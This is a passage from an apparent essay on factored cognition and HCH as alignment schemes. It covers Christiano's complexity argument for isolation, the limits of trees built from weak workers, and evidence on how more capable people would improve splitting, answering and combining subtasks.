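Harth notes that factored cognition was proposed for amplification for the sake of alignment, not because it was the best way to raise ability. People cannot give a model a reliable training signal on a task that is too hard for them to judge, but splitting the task reduces it to judgements they can make. A tree may therefore still serve its purpose even if it scores somewhat lower than one long chain of thought. Radhakrishnan and colleagues made such a trade, giving up about four points of accuracy for reasoning that depended more on its written steps.

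Christiano gives a mathematical reason why isolation might make a tree safer. He measures how complicated a question is by how unlikely a person would be to come up with it:

complexity of a question = −log(chance that the person, picking questions at random, would pick it)

One way to pick a question at random is to start from another question and take one of its subquestions. If many different questions lead to the same subquestion, a person is fairly likely to arrive at it, so its complexity is low. If each question has 16 subquestions and the person uses this method half the time, a subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as the chance of guessing the parent from it is no better than 1 in 32, which means it must leave out about five bits of information about the parent. Christiano hopes that repeated splitting will reduce a manipulative message to pieces too simple to manipulate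 anyone. But a copy may need the missing information to give a useful answer, so leaving it out can also make answers less accurate.

The safety purpose does not justify every loss. If a tree never gets beyond what its members could judge alone, people gain a trustworthy signal only for tasks they could already supervise. Yudkowsky adds that good people do not make a good system if they are following a program they do not understand. Christiano agrees that well-meaning people could carry out a harmful search without realising it. So the version of the threshold claim in which very limited workers run somebody else's program is true but of little use for alignment.

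### What a more capable person would change

If the model results carry over, a more capable person would improve different jobs on different tasks.

| Kind of task | Evidence | Job where more ability would show |
|---|---|---|
| A known procedure made of tiny steps | A small model made over a million correct Towers of Hanoi moves | Almost none |
| Easy to split, with hard pieces | Questions about company reports improved with a better answerer | Answering |
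| Hard to split, with easy pieces | Medical records tasks improved with a better planner | Splitting |
| Many partial answers to weigh up | Ought's judges missed gaps between subclaims and claims | Probably combining |
| The answer depends on links across the whole text | Chunking did not help models identify a hidden speaker | Little at any job |

Ability stops mattering at the top of the table because voting can correct the remaining errors once a person gets each step right more often than not. A genius and a careful clerk would both finish the puzzle. But this holds only if the copies don't all prefer the same wrong answer at any step, and a more capable person would probably have fewer steps where that happens.

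The largest gains should come from getting better at splitting unfamiliar problems. Both the GPT-3 model in Zhou's study and GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini did much better once people told them how to divide the work. In HCH nobody outside can do that, so the person's own skill at splitting sets the limit. The pairings of Qwen models suggest that this skill helps more when the answerers are also better. In HCH the two always improve together, because the same person does both jobs. That also avoids a problem in *DCAS*, where a strong planner may have written plans that a weaker model could not follow.

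Combining subanswers is the hardest job to predict, because no model study has varied it separately. The best evidence comes from the people who judged Ebert's reviews, who had to decide whether true subclaims were enough to establish a claim. They typically erred by accepting a plausible argument with a gap in it. Someone better at spotting such gaps would improve every level of the tree, since each level ends with the same decision.

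More time might matter as much as more ability. Before the relay began, Shah predicted that one hard puzzle would take at least 50 times as long in ten-minute turns as it would take a single person. In 2022 he said that 30-minute turns would have made him considerably more hopeful, even with harder problems. A cleverer person could still spend a whole ten-minute turn reading ten pages of notes, while an ordinary programmer with half an hour could read them and still have time to look for the bug.
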